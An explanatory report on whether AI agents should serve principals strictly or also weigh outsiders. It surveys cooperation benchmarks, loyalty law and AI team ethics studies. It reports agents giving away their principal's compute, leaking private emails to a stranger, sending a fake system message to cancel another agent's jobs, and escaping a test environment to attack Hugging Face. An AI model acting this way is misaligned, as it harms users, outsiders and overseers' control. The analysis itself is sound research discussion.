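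In theory, every remedy can sustain full cooperation, though the simpler form of reputation does so in a weaker sense than the others. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under each remedy, so the differences in the table depend on how the models responded to the chance to cooperate. Reputation had the worst results. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, and more information about a partner's past made the results worse. A judge shouldn't assume that publishing agents' records will make them cooperate.

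Contracts did well partly because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts would have made cooperation at least as good for each player as any alternative. In a game where one player must trust another to share the proceeds, most models proposed such contracts only 50% to 67% of the time. Less capable models struggled to use the mediator, which explains much of its disadvantage before users switched.

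The 80% figure for contracts is probably too optimistic for a large deployment. Players were told every payoff, and payments were automatic. In a group of two or three, a player that refuses a contract also risks its own gain, but if one firm in a hundred refuses, the others may go ahead without it. The benchmark also counts only the players' points, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same remedies could help agents collude against outsiders.

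### Agents that expect to think alike

Two agents that run the same model might cooperate without a contract if each expects the other to reach the same decision. Suppose an agent in the prisoner's dilemma believes that if it cooperates, its partner will cooperate with probability b, and that if it defects, its partner will defect too. It then expects 2b from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating is better when b is above 1/2. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's.

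In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told agents how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Six of nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching completely by a score of 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%. The effect was much weaker in a public goods game with more than two players.

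The signal is also easy to abuse. Kundu and colleagues told agents that the score came from comparing random dice rolls or coin tosses, which can't predict how a partner will act. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated anyway. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised the score as noise, but still sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. An agent that cooperates because of a false score gets 0 if its partner defects, so a dishonest seller could use such a score to exploit a buyer's agent.

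Scores based on the models' actual answers gave mixed results. When Kundu and colleagues measured similarity on questions about morality or personality, the agents achieved about 72% of the possible gain, roughly as much as with mediation in CoopEval. On a hard knowledge test, the models' answers differed so much that the figure was 2%. When the models judged their own similarity, it ranged from 40% to 80%. A high score is therefore useful only if someone trustworthy computes it from behaviour that predicts the choice at hand.

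### Match the remedy to the gap

Each remedy needs different information, so what the judge can find out may rule some of them out.

| Remedy | Condition it repairs | What someone has to know | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Those who gain have no way to pay the one who acts | Who gains, and roughly how much | Few firms join, or talks stall over price |
| Subsidy or fee | The private share is too small | The effect on others, or the buyer's shortfall | Money goes out but behaviour doesn't change |
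| Liability | Harm costs its source nothing | Who caused the harm, and how much | Firms hide incidents, or victims take fewer precautions |
| Condition of access | Free riders can't be excluded from the public good | Who has complied | Firms leave, or comply only on paper |
| Repetition, reputation and sanctions | Refusing today has no cost tomorrow | What each agent did, and whether it was a mistake | One refusal sets off many more |
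| Mediator or contract | No agent can rely on the others | The payoffs, and whether each party kept its word | Agents don't sign, or outsiders start to lose |
| Similarity score | Agents treat a near-copy as a stranger | How well the score predicts behaviour | High scores, but partners defect |

Remedies can also overshoot when two correct the same gap. Suppose a firm receives a subsidy of 9.9 for upgrading and would also owe its neighbours 9.9 in damages if it didn't. Its agent then counts the neighbours' gain twice. It would pay up to 21.8 for an upgrade worth 11.9 to all the firms together, so a seller could charge 20 and still find 100 buyers.

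## Decide whether agents should care about people other than their principals

Rules, payments and bargains change what a loyal agent's principal stands to gain. A developer could instead change the agent, so that it gives other people's gains and losses a weight w. A weight of 0 is strict loyalty, and at a weight of 1 a stranger counts as much as the principal. The agent acts when

gain to the principal + w × gain to everyone else ≥ cost.

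In the example of the 100 firms, where the upgrade costs 3, a fairly small weight is enough:

| Gain to buyer | Gain to the other 99 | Best for all 100 | Weights that lead to the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.9 | buy | any |
| 2 | 9.9 | buy | just over 0.10 or more |
| 2 | 0.5 | decline | any |
| 4 | −3.96 | decline | just over 0.25 or more |

An agent with a weight of 0.3 gets all four cases right, but unlike a loyal agent, it has to know what the upgrade does to the other firms. If it mistakes the third case for the second, it buys the upgrade, and its principal loses 1 while the other firms gain only 0.5.

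### Why a principal might want strict loyalty

A principal can judge a loyal agent solely by how well it served her. Suppose an agent pays $80 too much for a laptop. If it's supposed to be strictly loyal, she knows something went wrong. If it also cares about sellers, the $80 could be a mistake, a hidden commission or a kindness, and she can't easily tell which.

Hidden commissions are a real concern. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that companies which develop or deploy consumer agents should have a legal duty of loyalty to users, at first in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance. The duty would fall on the companies because software has no legal personhood and no assets with which to pay damages. It has four parts:

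- Disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent.
- Don't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm their interests.
- Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to other uses.
- Get her consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Disclosure alone wouldn't be enough, Genasci Smith and colleagues argue, because a user may never see the options that her agent rejected.

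Concern for strangers also gives strangers a way to influence the agent. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues describe a case where AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing bank details, medical records and other private data after someone other than the owner framed the request as urgent. Nobody had designed those agents to put strangers first, and an agent that gave weight to strangers' needs would have one more reason to comply.

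Finally, someone has to choose w and decide whom it covers. If the developer decides, its view of what people owe each other applies to every user. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that human values conflict and change, so they don't give training a single target. Strictly loyal agents leave such questions to the law, prices and bargaining, where the people affected can argue their own case.

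### What a duty of loyalty allows an agent to do to outsiders

A legal duty of loyalty is narrower than a duty to do anything the principal wants. In Cheong and colleagues' summary of US agency law, a human agent must act solely for the principal within the task but need obey only lawful instructions. Even when acting on the principal's behalf, the agent is personally liable to outsiders for its own negligence, fraud, misrepresentation or misuse of their property. The principal may be liable too.

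The table applies those rules to a human agent in situations like the ones in earlier sections.

| Action | Does loyalty to the principal require it? | Does the law protect the outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Bargain hard but honestly over a laptop | Yes, if she wants the lowest price | No |
| Decline an upgrade that would mostly help neighbours | Yes, if it costs her more than she gains | Only if declining is negligent |
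| Invent a rival offer to get a lower price | No | Yes, if it amounts to misrepresentation |
| Spend her money on a neighbour's upgrade without asking | No, this breaches the duty | No need |
| Spend her money on a neighbour's upgrade because she asked | Yes | No need |

The duty therefore permits free-riding and can even require it. The four obligations that Genasci Smith and colleagues propose protect only the user, not her neighbours. But the duty also lets her be generous by telling her agent to contribute.

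Cheong and colleagues doubt that these rules would work for AI agents without changes. The threat of liability makes a human agent careful because she could lose money, her reputation or her freedom. An AI agent has none of these to lose, and responsibility for its mistakes may be spread over the companies that trained it, host it and built the product around it. Cheong and colleagues also warn that undivided loyalty to a user could be dangerous if the agent ignored its provider's safety limits to serve that user.

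### Why some researchers want cooperation built in

Laws and prices work only when someone can notice a harm, measure it and trace it. Many harms are too small or too new for that. For example, no law limits how many restaurant tables an agent may hold for an hour, and few diners would sue over losing one. Only the agent making the bookings knows that it plans to cancel most of them, and it could avoid the harm with almost no inconvenience to its user.

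Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that developers train agents as though the rest of the world won't react. In the standard mathematical model, the chance of moving from state s to state s′ after action a is P(s′|s, a), which doesn't depend on the agent's policy π. Once many people use the agent, others adapt to it, and the chance becomes P_π(s′|s, a). The agent's performance in training then no longer predicts its performance in use.

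In their example, three competing reservation systems make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and hundreds of people are unable to dine while tables sit empty in fully booked restaurants. The agents end up harming the users they were loyal to. Trivedi and colleagues call such a strategy self-undermining because the harder an agent exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change it.

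They also point out that a developer can change an AI system within days, while laws and social norms take months or years to catch up. By then, people may depend on the new arrangement so heavily that it is hard to leave. This is probably the best argument against relying on law alone. Even if a good rule eventually arrives, the agent's own conduct has to protect outsiders until then.

The argument supports designing agents to cooperate more than making them altruistic. Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing agents against counterparties that adapt, designing institutions alongside the agents, and preserving people's ability to make their own decisions. None of these requires an agent to value a stranger's welfare for its own sake. They also warn that systems can collectively cause harm even if each is well aligned. For example, a considerate reservation agent might hold only two tables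 per user and still fill every restaurant if a million people use it.

People who want agents to consider others share one concern with defenders of strict loyalty. If an AI system decides by itself what is best for everyone, the people affected cannot contribute what they know or contest the result. They may then reject even a correct decision as illegitimate. So an agent that considers others still needs a way to hear from them.

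### Serving the user within limits

AI developers have mostly chosen a position between these two. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. The spec's foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and its other four values are minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to affected people's circumstances.

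How far this protects outsiders depends on who can override it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one. The firmest prohibitions are unchanged, and no user can override them. But users can now explicitly override the section on controlling side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. This may make little practical difference, since users could already permit many side effects. OpenAI also removed a section called "love humanity", which Mowshowitz would have preferred it to strengthen.

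Other changes benefit outsiders. A model should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when the task looks like a simulation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. It also shouldn't get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step to another agent.

Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how its Claude models should act and why, makes a similar distinction. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation but shouldn't represent that side's interests. So the designer's agent may haggle over a laptop but may not lie to the seller. Mowshowitz thinks the two companies differ in method, with OpenAI relying on principles and rules of action and Anthropic emphasising character and virtue.

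Such limits are better at preventing harm than at producing public goods. An agent that declines the upgrade worth 2 to its firm breaks no obvious prohibition, although the other firms miss out on 9.9. As a partial remedy, the Model Spec suggests pointing out consequences the user may have overlooked and letting her decide. The agent could tell the firm's owner what the upgrade would cost her and how much others would gain. If she cares enough about them to say yes, the agent can buy it and stay loyal.

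A judge should treat these documents as statements of intent. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### What altruism does to vaccination

In *The influence of altruism on influenza vaccination decisions*, Shim, Chapman and colleagues (2012) surveyed people about flu vaccination and found that concern for others played an important role in their choices. When they added altruism to an epidemic model, vaccination choices shifted from what was best for the individual towards what was best for the community, with much less illness and death. These health benefits come from the model, so the study didn't observe altruism preventing an outbreak.

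The earlier formula for a lasting infection shows how much altruism it takes. A loyal agent protects itself when the relative burden r is below π, its risk of infection without protection. The other 1 − π of the benefit goes to everyone else, so an agent with weight w protects itself when

r < π + w(1 − π).

Solving for the coverage at which agents stop gives

v\* = 1 − (1 − w)/(R0(1 − r)),

as long as w is no larger than r. With R0 = 5 and r = 0.5, the results are:

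| Weight on others | Coverage | Average cost per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 |

At a weight of 0.5, coverage reaches the threshold. A higher weight changes nothing, because there are no more infections to prevent. When protection is only a small burden (r = 0.1), a weight of 0.1 is enough.

These figures assume that every agent is considerate. Suppose instead that only 30% have a weight of 0.5 and the rest are strictly loyal. The considerate agents all buy protection, which lowers the risk to the loyal ones, so fewer loyal agents buy it. Total coverage stays at 60%, the same as if every agent were loyal. It rises only when more than 60% of agents are considerate. A developer with a small share of the market could therefore make its agents altruistic without preventing any infections.

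The same result holds in a milder form in the software library. If one firm's agent gives 30 instead of 20 out of concern for the other firm, the other firm's loyal agent cuts its gift from 20 to 15. The library gains a net 5, the considerate firm's payoff falls from 40 to 36.7, and the loyal firm's rises from 40 to 45.

### When considerate agents work in teams

Developers can train an agent to respect outsiders, but agents may stop doing so when they divide up a job among themselves. In a study led by Anthropic, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model on 12 tasks.

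In ten tasks, the agents wrote business proposals for a client. The researchers based these tasks on conduct that US regulators had alleged was unlawful, such as a bank raising its profits through discriminatory lending. In another task, the agents built a news recommender from data in which false stories tended to attract more views. In the last, they wrote a policy for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

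Each result had a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. For the proposals, the ethics score measured agreement with Anthropic's constitution. For the software, it fell as the system recommended more misinformation or missed more cases of sepsis. The table shows how the teams' scores differed from the single agents'.

| Task | Business score, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Claude Opus 4.1 | Ethics score, Claude Opus 4.5 |
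|---|---|---|---|
| Business proposals | +0.55 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommender | +0.09 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

With Opus 4.1, the teams served the client better than single agents did, but they served outsiders worse. Single agents refused more tasks, but that explains only about 22% of the ethics gap in the proposals. People who rated 74 proposals without knowing which came from teams also found a gap, with averages of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents.

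The transcripts suggest two causes. A manager agent split the job into parts, and agents with a narrow part, such as financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole. Agents with broader roles raised concerns, but the others ignored them and left them out of later emails. Simple review steps didn't eliminate the gap. In the software tasks, reviewing agents tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

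The newer model nearly closed the gap between single agents and teams in two of the three settings, so better training of individual agents can help a team. In the third setting, the news recommender, it made both single agents and teams more careful but didn't narrow the gap. Shen and colleagues found no overall gap for two GPT models, but this is only weakly reassuring because GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores even when working alone, and teams of GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

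Each team worked for one client, so the study doesn't test what happens when agents with rival principals meet. It does show that tests of a team's members aren't enough to predict how the team will treat outsiders. A firm that deploys a team should therefore test the whole team. It could also write the limits that protect outsiders into every subtask, since the teams tended to drop any constraint that a subtask didn't mention.

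### Caring about the wrong party

Agents can also show concern for someone a judge doesn't have in mind. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested how five models treat other AI agents. In one test, an agent had just enough slots on a shared computing system to finish its jobs before a deadline. A second agent then arrived and couldn't run anything unless the first gave up some of its slots.

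Every model gave up slots in some runs, Grok 4.3 most often and GPT-5.5 next. The slots were there for the first agent's task, so its principal would lose out. Unless she would have agreed, the agent's apparent generosity was disloyal to her. The agent was also helping another piece of software, so whether any person benefited depends on what the second agent was working on.

The models' concern was uneven too. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro treated agents from their own model family better than other agents. Opus 4.8 also showed more concern when the other agent expressed more distress, so a dishonest seller's agent might get a better price by pleading. Some agents tried deception. One agent that was refused slots sent the other a fake system message telling it to cancel its jobs. The agents that received such messages generally recognized them as fake.

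Helpfulness between agents can lead them to join in wrongdoing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Cassel and colleagues cite an independent investigation by the research organisation METR, which found that agents joined the attack out of a general inclination to help their peers, and that some sacrificed their own scores to do so. It isn't clear that they cared about each other's welfare, because they may have seen the group as a single self. Either way, a developer that wants considerate agents has to specify whom they should consider.

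### Would considerate agents survive competition?

Suppose 60 of the 100 firms have considerate agents that buy the upgrade worth 2, and the other 40 have loyal agents that don't. Each firm with a considerate agent gains 4.9 a month, and each firm with a loyal one gains 6. A firm that switches from a considerate agent to a loyal one is 1 better off, but if all 60 do, no firm gains anything. Considerate agents became less common for this kind of reason when Willis and colleagues let simulated users in large groups copy whoever earned more.

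Vaccination has the same weakness. If 70% of agents are considerate and protected, each bears a burden of 0.5, while a loyal agent without protection has an expected loss of only 0.33. Users who compare results will switch to loyal agents until coverage falls back to 60%.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition favours cooperative agents only under certain conditions, in reply to people who expect it to do so because users and regulators will reject other agents. The same parties have to meet repeatedly and recognise each other, they need ways to reward and punish, and the process has to work before too much damage accumulates. But AI agents often deal with each other anonymously or through intermediaries, and a developer can retrain an agent or release it under another name.

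When those conditions do hold, agents may not need to care about others. In CoopEval, for example, self-interested agents cooperated once it benefited them. Considerate agents are therefore most useful where cooperating doesn't benefit the agent, but competition is also most likely to eliminate them there.

They could still last in such places for three reasons. Some principals want their agents to consider others and will accept a lower return. A law can require the same limits of every developer, so that nobody gains by switching. Finally, switching may be more trouble than it is worth. If one developer served the 60 considerate firms, each firm would be 4.9 a month better off than if none of them bought the upgrade, although each could gain another 1 a month by leaving. The developer could keep them if leaving cost more than that.

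### Facts that favour each view

| What to find out | Strict loyalty within the law is more suitable if | Limits or regard for others are more suitable if |
|---|---|---|
| Can the people affected refuse? | Nothing happens without their agreement | They have no say |
| Can the law repair the harm? | Victims can trace it and win compensation | It is irreversible, or small for each of many victims |
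| Does the agent know its effect on others? | It would have to guess, or rely on what strangers tell it | It can measure the effect itself |
| How will other agents respond? | They will do less if this one does more | They will follow its example, or one developer runs most of them |
| Can users switch to a less considerate agent? | Yes, and they would gain by it | No, or the same rule binds every developer |
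| Does another remedy already cover the effect? | A fee or subsidy already reflects it | No remedy is in place |

The last row matters because regard for others, like a second remedy, can lead an agent to count its neighbours' gain twice.

Whether an agent should care about people other than its principal can depend on the task, even when the agent and principal stay the same. When the agent haggles over a laptop, the seller can refuse, so honest loyalty is enough. When it downloads pages from a volunteer's website, the host has little control over the downloads and the agent can count its own requests, so a fixed limit on repeat downloads works better than loyalty alone. When it considers a security upgrade that would mostly help strangers, it can estimate the benefit and ask its principal whether she wants to pay.
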